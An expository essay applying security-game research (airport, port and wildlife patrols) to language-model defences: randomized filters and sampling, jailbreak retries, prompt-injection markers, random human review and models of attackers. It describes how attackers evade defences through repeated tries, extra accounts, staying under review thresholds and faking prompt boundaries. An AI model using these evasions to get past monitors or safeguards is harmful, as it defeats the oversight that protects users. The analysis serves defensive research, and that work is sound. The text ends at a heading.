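The Coast Guard released patrol records from Boston. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on the fifth day of the week and fell sharply on the second, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. With PROTECT, the second-day drop disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard redrew its patrol areas at the same time, so the two periods are not exactly comparable. Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard chose Boston partly for its simple geography, which may also have made the port an easy first case.

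People can mistake a random schedule for a faulty one. A Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test and asked whether the program was broken. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, there is an 8% chance that no patrol starts at a given hour, so on average about two of the 24 hours will have no patrol starts.

The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers, who assessed the port from the viewpoint of al-Qaeda and its affiliates. They judged the patrols a better deterrent after PROTECT was introduced than before. An and colleagues give no figures for this. The Coast Guard had also improved its instructions to boat crews, which may account for some of the change.

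Another exercise directly compared game-theoretic schedules with schedules made by people. Eighty officers in 23 teams patrolled ten stations on a metro line for eight hours, and the game-theoretic schedules gave a better security presence.

### Why it is harder to show that attacks fell

Checkpoints at the Los Angeles airport caught many more offenders after ARMOR was introduced. They detected four drug offences in the 15 months before its introduction and 30 in 2008. But a larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, so they would probably have caught more offenders anyway. In Boston, crews filed no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards, with no extra boats.

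Such counts are hard to interpret even when the number of patrols stays the same. A higher count might mean better patrols or more crime, and a patrol that deterred every offender would find nothing. The people caught may also differ from the attackers in the model. In January 2009, officers at the airport checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one stop, but Jain and colleagues do not report that any of the people involved had planned to attack the airport.

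Attacks on any one airport are so rare that counting them is a poor way to test ARMOR. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every ten years on average without ARMOR. The probability of a decade without an attack would be 37% if ARMOR had no effect and 61% if it halved the rate, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that ARMOR worked. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody can count the attacks that security deterred. They also consider it impractical at best, and unethical at worst, to switch a security system on and off to measure its effect.

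Fare evasion happens every day and a failed inspection does little harm, so researchers can test patrol schedules in a controlled experiment. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports a 21-day controlled trial on Los Angeles trains in 2013. The trial compared game-theoretic schedules with random ones that officers adjusted using their knowledge of current conditions. The game-theoretic schedules led to significantly more captures, warnings and recorded violations. This is the best evidence that a security game improved results in the field, but the trial measured how many evaders officers caught and did not establish that fewer people travelled without a ticket.

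The PAWS trials have a similar limit. In the first, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled parts of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda that the model rated as risky. They found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In the second, which covered 27 areas over eight months, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in areas rated high-risk as in areas rated low-risk. The model predicts where snares are, but the second trial did not compare it with the rangers' own judgement, and neither trial measured whether poaching fell.

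Language-model developers can measure attacks more easily than airport police can. Taylor and colleagues contrast physical security with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, analysts can often classify past cases correctly, and companies can test several defences at once on live data. A developer can likewise assign users at random to different versions of its filters and compare how often attacks succeed. The developer will still miss successful attacks that its judge does not detect.

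### Which systems stayed in use

In *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (Route Fifty, 2016), Tambe said that all the applications were still in use. By then ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by his former students, and the Coast Guard was using PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. Perrault and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the airport police had used ARMOR for ten years and that the air marshals were still using IRIS. PAWS was being added to SMART, software that more than 800 protected areas had adopted. They did not mention GUARDS, which was still under evaluation in 2012, and they described fare inspection as a testbed. The latest of these accounts is from 2020, so they do not show which systems are running in 2026.

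The agencies' continued use of the software suggests that schedulers found it helpful. Jain and colleagues call this use perhaps the most conclusive evidence of the software's merits, but ARMOR also saved the police a great deal of routine work, which gave them a reason to keep it regardless of its effect on attackers.

### The conditions that made these games solvable

The targets in these deployments can be listed. The airport has eight terminals, and the air marshals' thousands of flights can be imported from a database. Finding the attacker's best response then means calculating a payoff for each target and taking the largest. This method doesn't work for a language model's prompts, which are far too numerous to list. A developer could list kinds of misuse instead, much as GUARDS lists areas of an airport, but it would then be unclear what it means to cover one. A marshal is either on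 a flight or not, whereas a filter for questions about weapons stops some wordings and misses others, and nobody knows what proportion it would stop among wordings that no one has tried.

The payoffs in ARMOR and IRIS also depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender covers it. The solver can therefore use one probability per target instead of considering every combination of patrols. Mosaic attacks don't meet this condition because the harm depends on the combination of answers.

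Patrols are scarce, so the police have to choose where to send them. Language model developers face the same scarcity only with protections that take more labor or compute, such as human review or a slow second model, since a lightweight filter can check every prompt. A developer that randomizes has one advantage over the police, because software can carry out the chosen probabilities exactly, while a patrol may miss its train.

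The standard security game assumes that the attacker learns the defender's probabilities by watching, and only then attacks. Attackers can also study a public language model before they do serious harm with it, but a user who sends test prompts is already attacking, and adjusts to each reply. *Opportunistic Security Game* (2017) introduces a separate model for offenders on urban transport who strike repeatedly, react to what they see at the time and know little about the overall patrol strategy. Many people who try to jailbreak chatbots probably resemble these offenders more than they resemble terrorists planning a single attack.

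Most public chatbots don't fit the assumption that attackers risk a large loss and mostly attack once. In the sample payoffs from Jain and colleagues, coverage above 75% deterred the attacker because getting caught carried a penalty of 10. Without that penalty, the attacker would expect 30(1 − *c*), which is positive unless coverage is complete. A user whose jailbreak fails usually loses a few seconds, though a developer can increase the penalty somewhat by suspending accounts.

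Finally, experts could put numbers on the payoffs. At Los Angeles airport they could use the number of lives at risk, but even there, choosing the numbers was not easy. In their work on GUARDS, Pita and colleagues warn that a security agency may rate every successful attack as −10 for itself and 10 for the attacker, which gives the software no way to set priorities. The harm from a language model's answer is harder to estimate because it depends on what the user does next and whether the same information was available elsewhere. A judge can score every answer, but its score usually reflects whether the text breaks a rule, and two answers that break the same rule can do very different amounts of damage. The attackers' payoffs are also uncertain, because attackers range from curious teenagers to criminal groups. A developer could model them as separate types, as ARMOR does, or assume a zero-sum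 game, as PROTECT did at first. The zero-sum assumption is simpler, but it implies that every attacker most wants what the developer most wants to prevent.

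## When randomizing the defence helps

Random checkpoints suited Los Angeles airport because officers were scarce and attackers had a lot to lose if caught. A mixed strategy helps a defender that cannot cover everything and faces an attacker who may know the probabilities but not the next random choice. Randomizing helps only if a failed attack also harms the attacker, or at least uses up a chance that is hard to replace.

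A developer could randomize the model's answers, which filter or model handles each query, or which conversations get expensive review. These options differ in how well they meet the conditions.

| What is random | Can the defender cover everything? | Can the attacker know the draw in advance? | What does a failed try cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled answer | Yes, if the model can answer safely every time | No | Almost nothing |
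| The filter or model | Often, by running several at once | Only if the draw stays fixed | Little, unless failures lead to a ban |
| The conversations under review | No, because reviewers are scarce | No | The account, or more |

### Retrying against the two checks

In the example with two checks, the attacker had a single try. Suppose instead that the attacker picks one family and can try it *N* times, that the defender draws a fresh check each time, and that the harm counts once however many tries succeed. If the defender checks for family 1 with probability *c*, the expected harm is

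4(1 − *cᴺ*) from family 1 and 2(1 − (1 − *c*)*ᴺ*) from family 2.

With *c* = 2/3, at least one of five tries at family 1 succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 0.87, so the expected harm is 3.47. A defender that always checks for family 1 loses only 2, because family 1 never gets past it. The defender can choose *c* to suit the number of tries, but this helps little once the attacker has more than a few.

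| Tries | Loss with *c* = 2/3 | Best *c* | Loss with best *c* | Loss if always checking for family 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.73 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 2 |

At five tries, the best mixture beats the fixed rule by less than 0.0001. With unlimited tries, any mixture that sometimes skips the check for family 1 eventually lets family 1 through and loses 4.

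The defender could draw one check per account and keep it. Repeating the same attack is then useless, so an attacker with one account and only one kind of attack does expected harm of 4/3, as before. But an attacker who can use both families can try family 1 first. If it fails, the account must have the check for family 1, so family 2 will work. The expected harm is then 4(1 − *c*) + 2*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1, where the defender no longer randomizes. An attacker with five accounts also gets five separate draws, so the defender has to tie the draw to something that attackers can't easily get more of.

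### Making failure expensive

Now suppose that the attacker can try as often as it likes but pays *k* for each failure, and that a success is worth as much to the attacker as it costs the defender. One try is worth

4(1 − *c*) − *kc* with family 1 and 2*c* − *k*(1 − *c*) with family 2.

If both amounts are negative, the attacker does best not to start. Once *k* exceeds 2√2, or about 2.83, the defender can make both negative by setting *c* to about 0.59, and its loss falls to zero. No fixed check could do this at any penalty, because attacks from the unchecked family never fail. If *k* is below 2.83, the defender can deter only one of the families, and its best possible loss is 2 again.

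Randomizing therefore helps the defender a lot in this example once the attacker loses enough from each failure, but a loss of 2.83 per failure is about 70% of what the attacker gains from the more harmful family. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence that gives ambiguous replies to suspicious queries to use up the attacker's time. But if a success is worth a week's work to an attacker, each failure would have to take up days of their time rather than minutes.

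Bans can impose such a penalty. If every caught attack ends the account, and the attacker can't get another, the attacker is back to one try and the loss is 4/3. If only half of caught attacks lead to a ban, the best mixture loses 1.69, which is still better than 2. But honest users also face the check repeatedly. With a false alarm on one prompt in a thousand, banning at the first alarm would remove 63% of honest users by their thousandth prompt. A developer therefore has to wait for stronger evidence, which gives attackers more tries.

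### Sampled answers

Sampling an answer at random from a language model is formally a mixed strategy, but it has no value as a defence if the model could give a safe answer every time, because mixing in unsafe answers adds no protection. Wen and colleagues rule out such mixing by requiring every answer with positive probability to be safe.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how repeating a request affects Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They used 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, at a common default temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, the model gave no harmful answer to any of the plain requests. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, a judge based on Qwen3 found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. They call this "probabilistic suppression", because the training makes unsafe answers rare without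 removing them. A cruder test that only looked for refusal phrases put the figure at 100%, but some of the answers it counted were incoherent or off topic. The figure of one half may also be too high, because the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

If every request had the same chance of success per try, that chance would be about 0.7%. Requests probably differ a lot, which changes how quickly risk grows with more tries. For example, if every request has a 1% chance of success per try, 100 tries at each will break 63% of them. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the average chance per try is also 1%, but 100 tries at each will break only 1% of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as unknown and models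 it with a distribution instead of a single average.

A developer could set the temperature to zero so that repeating a prompt gives the same answer. This may help only a little, because an attacker can also reword the prompt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated tries count only if they are really different, and that the difference can come from the attacker's prompts or from randomness in the model or its defence. A fixed answer removes only that randomness. Safety tests at temperature zero, like those of Self-RedTeam, miss whatever risk sampling adds in a product that runs at a higher temperature.

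Randomness does at least slow attackers down. An attacker needs about 145 tries on average to get an answer that has a 0.7% chance of appearing, which is more than most curious users will make. Those tries also leave about 144 failures in the developer's logs. But a program can send that many requests in minutes, so the delay is useful mainly if a person or another program is monitoring for repeated failures.

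### Randomized classifiers

The theory of randomized filters comes mostly from research on image classifiers. An attacker makes a small change to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and the defender can draw a classifier at random for each picture. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that this game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies for yes-or-no classification if the attacker incurs a small penalty for making changes. They also proved that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better. The second classifier is a best response to the optimal attack on the first, so an attack tailored to one tends to fail on the other. Without the penalty, a fixed equilibrium can exist, because the attacker has no reason to avoid pointless changes.

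Their experiment seemed to support this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the mixture labelled 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacks. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack in this test was too weak. It maximized the average error of the two classifiers. For linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a blend of the two that the defence never uses. The resulting change to a picture may fool neither classifier, even when another change would certainly fool one of them and so succeed half the time.

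Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works on the classifiers one after another and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's accuracy. In their version of the experiment, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the old attack to 40.7% under the new one, below the single classifier's 45.7%. The best mixture used the first classifier every time.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomize too, and proves that the game then always has approximate mixed equilibria, in which the defender's guarantee can be made as close as desired to the best possible. In the paper's example, half of the data lies at 0 and belongs to class A, and the rest is split between −1 and 1 and belongs to class B. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers B only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2.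 Under attack, either classifier used alone is wrong every time. If the defender picks between them at random, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and fails half the time, so the total error falls to 3/4. On real images the gain was much smaller. Mixtures did a little over one percentage point better than a single classifier, and training two classifiers took about four times as long as training one.

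Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out when such a mixture helps. They define a "matching penny gap", named after a game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. It measures how often an attacker could fool the classifiers separately but not with the same change. For a mixture,

expected error = average error of its members − average gap.

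A mixture beats its best fixed member only if the gap between the average member's loss and the mixture's loss is larger than the difference between the average member's loss and the best member's. The same calculation applies to the two checks. With *c* = 2/3, the fixed rules lose 2 and 4, or 8/3 on average, and the mixture loses 4/3. The gap is therefore 4/3, which is larger than the 2/3 by which the average is worse than the best fixed rule.

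Their other main result, however, is that for any random yes-or-no classifier, there is a fixed one that does at least as well against attack. The fixed classifier answers yes when the random one's probability of answering yes is above a suitable cut-off. In the example by Meunier and colleagues, the mixture never answers B with a probability above one half, so a cut-off of one half gives a classifier that always answers A. Its error under attack is 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the mixture, but a classifier that always gives the same answer is of little use, like a model that refuses every request.

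A language-model filter also makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to block a query. If running all the filters on every query is practical, the developer should therefore combine their results by a fixed rule instead of picking one filter at random. In the example with two checks, running both would reduce the loss to zero. Random choice makes sense when running them all is impractical. The developer also needs to choose the combining rule carefully. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves that a fixed classifier that averages its members' scores can be worse than all of them, whereas a random mixture is never worse than its worst member.

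With more than two possible labels, a mixture of classifiers can do better than every fixed classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where randomizing significantly reduces the lowest achievable error. A language model chooses among far more than two answers, so randomizing might help it too, but the result requires particular structure in the data that nobody has shown for prompts.

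These theorems all concern the expected error on one try. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied attackers who submit the same input repeatedly. A random classifier that is right with probability *p* stays right through *N* independent tries with probability *pᴺ*, while a fixed one gives the same answer every time. They tested this on a defence that classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes a vote. Against repeated tries, a version that reused the same noise every time was more robust than the original.

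Fixing the noise sometimes weakened a defence. One defence adds noise to the picture and then cleans it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning or the vote, which a developer can keep without the randomness. They add that fixed defences are easier to test thoroughly, and the history of the two-classifier mixture supports this.

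### Moving targets for language models

Security engineers call a defence that keeps changing its configuration a *moving target defence*. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that for language models this can mean picking one of several models at random for each query. Like the two checks, this defence is weak against repeated tries. If an attack always works on one of ten models and never on the others, an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

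*SmoothLLM* (2023), an early randomized defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote over the results. It is meant to break attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. The findings of Lucas and colleagues suggest that much of the protection comes from the vote, and that a developer could try reusing the same random changes.

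Randomization is more promising when the attacker has to guess a secret. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), the software puts each user's input between two markers drawn from a fixed set and tells the model where the input begins and ends. An attacker who knew the markers could write a fake end marker and follow it with instructions that seem to come from the developer. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generate a new pair for every request, because a leaked marker from a fixed set remains useful to attackers. In one of their tests, the older version leaked its markers 47% of the time and the new version never did.

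If a marker has a billion equally likely values, an attacker who makes a thousand guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, so repetition hardly helps. By contrast, randomizing between the two checks allowed only two possible draws, and each attack beat one of them.

But an attack may succeed without guessing the secret. Against one disguised attack, the new version cut the success rate from 88% to 38%. If tries are independent, at least one of five would succeed 91% of the time, so the improvement matters mostly against attackers who get one chance, such as someone who plants an instruction in a document an agent will read once. Dorzhiev and Liu tested a fixed list of 16 attacks, not attackers who adapted to the defence. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed attack had never worked.

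### Random review of conversations

Expensive review best meets the conditions for useful randomization. People can read only a small share of conversations, and users need not know which ones. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games for this kind of problem. In its evaluation game, the targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the defender divides human experts and weaker models among them. The paper recommends random audits because attackers who learn even part of a fixed pattern can avoid the audits. It does not test this approach.

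Reviewing conversations at random can help against misuse that takes many conversations, such as running a fraud. Suppose reviewers read 1% of conversations, recognize misuse when they see it, and can stop the user for good. Someone who needs 100 harmful conversations escapes review 37% of the time, and someone who needs 300 escapes 5% of the time. Random review does little against a user who needs a single answer, because the user already has the answer by the time anyone reads the conversation.

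The consequences of getting caught may still deter such a user, as they deterred the attacker under the airport's sample payoffs once coverage passed 75%. If the attacker gains *g* from an unreviewed success and loses *L* if caught, the same calculation shows that the review rate must exceed *g*/(*g* + *L*) to deter the attack.

If the penalty for getting caught equals the value of a success, reviewers have to read more than half of all conversations to deter attackers. Reading 1% is enough only if the penalty is at least 99 times that value. Losing a free account is far too small a penalty, but losing a company's access or facing prosecution might be large enough.

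The reviewing workload also depends on the number of honest users, unlike the workload of a patrol guarding an airport terminal. Suppose misuse of a chemistry assistant is worth 6 to an attacker, misuse of a coding assistant is worth 2, and getting caught has a payoff of -10. Deterrence requires reviewing 37.5% of chemistry conversations and 16.7% of coding conversations. With 1,000 chemistry conversations and 100,000 coding conversations a day, a developer would need 375 chemistry reviews and about 16,700 coding reviews. A developer with capacity for 1,000 reviews can deter the chemistry attacks, but the remaining reviews cover only 0.6% of coding conversations, so attackers would switch to the coding assistant. That is still an improvement if misusing the coding assistant does less harm.

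An automated filter can reduce reviewers' work by picking out suspicious conversations. If reviewers read everything above a fixed score and nothing below it, attackers can learn to stay just under that score. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that the defender's equilibrium strategy in a similar general-sum game is to randomize among several thresholds. A developer could use a simple version of this strategy by reviewing most high-scoring conversations and a small random share of the rest. The random share would also help the developer estimate how much misuse the filter misses.

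Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such games are hard to set up for AI systems. Many tasks span several areas of use, so they are hard to divide into separate targets, and human and automated reviewers make different kinds of mistakes. The developer also has to estimate how much attackers value each kind of misuse, often from little more than jailbreak logs and red-team records. In the chemistry example, if a success were worth 12 to the attacker instead of 6, a review rate of 37.5% would no longer deter the attacker.

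## Errors in the model of the attacker

A defender that commits first has to predict how attackers will respond. It can misjudge what they want (as in the chemistry example), how well they choose among the available attacks, or which attacks they can carry out. Security game researchers studied the first two errors closely, partly in experiments with hundreds of people. The third error probably matters most in co-training, because the defended model learns to withstand the attacks its training partner can produce.

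*PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, by Shieh, An and colleagues, gives payoffs for a two-target game small enough to work through by hand.

| Target | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose a single patrol covers target 1 with probability *c* and target 2 otherwise. The attacker expects 4 − 8*c* from attacking target 1 and 3*c* − 1 from attacking target 2. The defender expects 8*c* − 3 if target 1 is attacked and 10 − 17*c* if target 2 is. At the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, *c* is 5/11, or about 0.455. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets and picks target 2, which is better for the defender, who gets 2.27.

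### What attackers want

Now suppose a successful attack on target 1 is worth 5 to the attacker, not 4 as the defender assumed. With *c* still at 5/11, the attacker expects 0.91 from target 1 and 0.36 from target 2, so it attacks target 1 and the defender gets 0.64.

The defender could instead ignore the attacker's payoffs and make its worst outcome as good as possible. Setting 8*c* − 3 equal to 10 − 17*c* gives *c* = 0.52 and a payoff of 1.16 wherever the attack comes. A defender that believed the game was zero-sum would do the same, so assuming a zero-sum game is a cautious way to deal with attackers whose aims are unknown. Here, a defender that does so gives up about half of the 2.27 it could have had if its estimates were right.

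The Coast Guard's game for Boston was zero-sum, and Shieh and colleagues simulated errors in the model of the attacker by adding random noise to the attacker's payoffs. The defender's average result improved, because an attacker whose payoffs differ slightly from the zero-sum ones doesn't always pick the target that hurts the defender most.

Paulus and colleagues reject zero-sum rewards for AdvGame, their co-training method, because the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. Their judge compares two replies to a harmful request by how well each one deflects, which means steering the user towards safe information on a related subject. On a scale of 0 to 10, a constructive redirection earns 8 to 10, a bare refusal 3 to 5, and either gibberish or a full answer 0 to 2. A zero-sum attacker would therefore gain as much from provoking gibberish as from getting a full answer.

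AdvGame rewards its attacker when the defended model complies on harmful seeds or deflects on benign ones. Hardly anyone outside research tries to get an innocent question deflected, so the benign half of the attacker's job actually represents honest users who phrase things oddly and whose interests are not opposed to the developer's.

At an exact equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the gibberish trick would fail because the defender could always give a readable refusal instead. The objection is that training might spend its time on gibberish and never come near the equilibrium. This is plausible, but Paulus and colleagues report no zero-sum version of AdvGame that would test it. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam, which is zero-sum, and a version of AdvGame that uses a similar learning algorithm, GRPO. On Qwen2.5 7B, 41.1% of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded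 against Self-RedTeam and 22.3% against this version of AdvGame. The two methods also differ in their judges and in whether attacker and defender share weights, so dropping the zero-sum objective may explain only part of the gap. A defender trained without that objective also has no guaranteed payoff against an attacker who wants gibberish, for instance to make a service unusable.

### Attackers who make mistakes

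In ARMOR and IRIS, the modeled attacker always picks the best target. People often don't, because they may overlook small differences in value or have watched too few patrols to know the probabilities. In the two-target game, the attacker is indifferent between the targets at *c* = 5/11, but the defender's payoff differs by 1.64 between them.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) introduces COBRA, a planner that allows for both failings. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target worth within ε of the best one, and prepares for the choice that is worst for the defender. With ε = 0.25 in the example, the defender raises *c* to just above 0.477, so that target 1 is worth more than ε less than the attacker's best target, and earns about 1.88. COBRA also allows for anchoring, in which people with little evidence start by believing that all options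 are equally likely and adjust too little. In an experiment with 218 people and 2,960 games based on Los Angeles airport, the version with both features earned significantly more than the plan for a perfect attacker. In some cases even a simple baseline beat that plan.

The weakness of COBRA is its cut-off. An attacker whose mistake costs slightly more than ε falls outside the plan, and COBRA puts no limit on the damage. *Quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995, has no cut-off. The attacker may pick any target, but picks better ones more often. If *Uᵢ* is its expected payoff from target *i*, it chooses that target with probability

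*qᵢ* = exp(λ*Uᵢ*) / [the sum of exp(λ*Uⱼ*) over all targets *j*].

The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses the better target. At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In the example with *c* = 0.5, target 1 is worth 0 to the attacker and target 2 is worth 0.5. An attacker with λ = 1 picks target 2 with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or 62%. With λ = 3, the probability rises to 82%.

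If both players choose this way, each responding to the other's actual probabilities, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, or logit equilibrium when they use the formula above. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) adds noise only to the attacker's choices, because the defender has software to compute its strategy. The paper also tests prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. In its online experiments, the plan based on quantal response earned significantly more than COBRA.

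The Coast Guard's PROTECT modeled attackers with quantal response, but its builders had no record of terrorist attacks on Boston from which to estimate λ. Coast Guard experts ruled out both an attacker who chooses targets at random and a perfectly rational one, and with Boston's payoffs an attacker with λ = 4 already concentrated on a single target. Shieh and colleagues therefore considered values from 0.5 to 4 and chose 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range. In simulations, the resulting plan did better for every λ in the range than a plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew when patrols didn't carry out the plan exactly. But the simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula, so these results are weak evidence about whether real attackers do.

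The Boston game was zero-sum, so planning for a perfect attacker guaranteed a limit on the defender's expected loss against any attacker. PROTECT gave up that guarantee. The example with two checks shows this trade-off. The equilibrium defender checks for family 1 with probability 2/3 and has an expected loss of 4/3 against any attacker. A defender confident that the attacker follows quantal response with λ = 1 does best to raise this probability to about 0.72, which lowers its expected loss by about 0.03 if it is right. If the attacker is instead perfect, the expected loss rises by 0.11, to 1.44.

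### Fitting a model or guarding against a wrong one

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, limit how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake, without modeling how people choose. Under their planner, MATCH, if the attacker loses some amount by choosing a worse target, the defender may lose at most a fixed multiple of that amount. They set the multiple to 1. A multiple of zero gives the defender the max-min guarantee, and a very large one gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

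The table compares the plans in the two-target game. The last column gives the defender's average payoff if the attacker follows quantal response with λ = 3.

| Plan | *c* | Attack on target 2 | Attack on target 1 | Average, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attacker | 0.455 | 2.27 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Quantal response, λ = 3 | 0.474 | 1.94 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
| MATCH | 0.500 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
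| Max-min | 0.520 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

With MATCH, an attacker who wrongly picks target 1 loses 0.5, and so does the defender. The defender's plan for a perfect attacker gets 1.45 against a quantal-response attacker with any finite λ, because that attacker splits evenly between two targets of equal value.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response plan on people recruited online, who tried to rob one of eight gates protected by three guards. Across all their tests, 363 people played 8,823 games. In 100 newly generated sets of payoffs, MATCH earned the defender significantly more in 42, the quantal response plan did in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. People's choices also differed significantly from the quantal response predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. Even in the 17 where the predictions were acceptable, the plan based on them outperformed MATCH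 only 3 times.

A bad estimate of λ might have explained these results, so Pita and colleagues re-estimated it for each of 15 games that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that λ depends more on a game's payoffs than on the people playing it. With the new values, MATCH still won 8 of the 15 games and lost none. Choosing only games that MATCH had already won biases this second comparison in its favour, but the predictions still failed the test of fit in all 15.

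One explanation is that people don't weigh payoffs by their probabilities, as the formula for *Uᵢ* requires. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected payoff with a cruder sum:

*w₁* × coverage + *w₂* × reward + *w₃* × penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues call this model subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR). From the choices of 33 people in 10 games, they estimated weights of −9.85 for the chance of being caught, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore deterred people as much as a 2.7-point drop in reward. The players seem to have looked mainly at their chance of being caught. Nguyen and colleagues counted SUQR's predictions as acceptable for 51% of the payoff sets from the MATCH study, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

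They then tested plans based on SUQR against MATCH in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. One group of players consisted of 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The table gives the number of payoff sets, out of 22, in which each plan earned the defender significantly more.

| Players and game | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
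| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

SUQR's lead is largest when its weights were fitted to the same kind of people playing the same kind of game. The lead shrinks with new people or a larger game, but refitting the weights once data is available restores most of it. The experts chose somewhat better than the online workers (estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77) but were far from perfect. SUQR's plan beat the plan for a perfect attacker in all 22 payoff sets, significantly in 19.

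MATCH also improved when Nguyen and colleagues gave it the SUQR utility and used SUQR to choose its multiple. SUQR then beat it 5 times and lost to it 3 times. A defender can therefore use a behaviour model and still limit the harm from its errors. This seems sensible when the data come from a different population than the attackers.

The poacher models behind PAWS belong to the same line of work and learn from rangers' records. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes earlier learned models for using past attacks without accounting for how attackers adapt after a success or a failure. A developer who fits a model to last month's jailbreak logs has the same problem, because users share the prompts that worked and drop the ones that didn't.

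A wrong model of the attacker can also fit all the data the defender sees. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines a *conjectural* equilibrium for a leader who doesn't know how the follower thinks. The leader picks the best strategy according to its model of the follower, which must be the model in a given family that comes closest to the follower's actual behaviour. Suppose the defender of the two targets believes it faces a perfect attacker, so it sets *c* just above 5/11 and expects attacks on target 2. If the attacker actually hits target 2 out of habit, whatever the coverage, every attack is consistent with the defender's belief. The defender keeps getting about 2.27 and never finds out that it could get 10 by always guarding target 2. Testing this would be risky, because a perfect attacker would respond by hitting target 1, leaving the defender with −3.

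All these experiments asked people to make one choice from a short list. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys programs that play against people and reports that equilibrium strategies mostly did badly in negotiations but well in security games, especially when they allowed for human error. Kraus suggests that they did better in security games because the attacker makes few decisions. Someone who spends an hour trying to jailbreak a chatbot, changing approach after each refusal, makes many more, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaking.

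### The training attacker as a quantal responder

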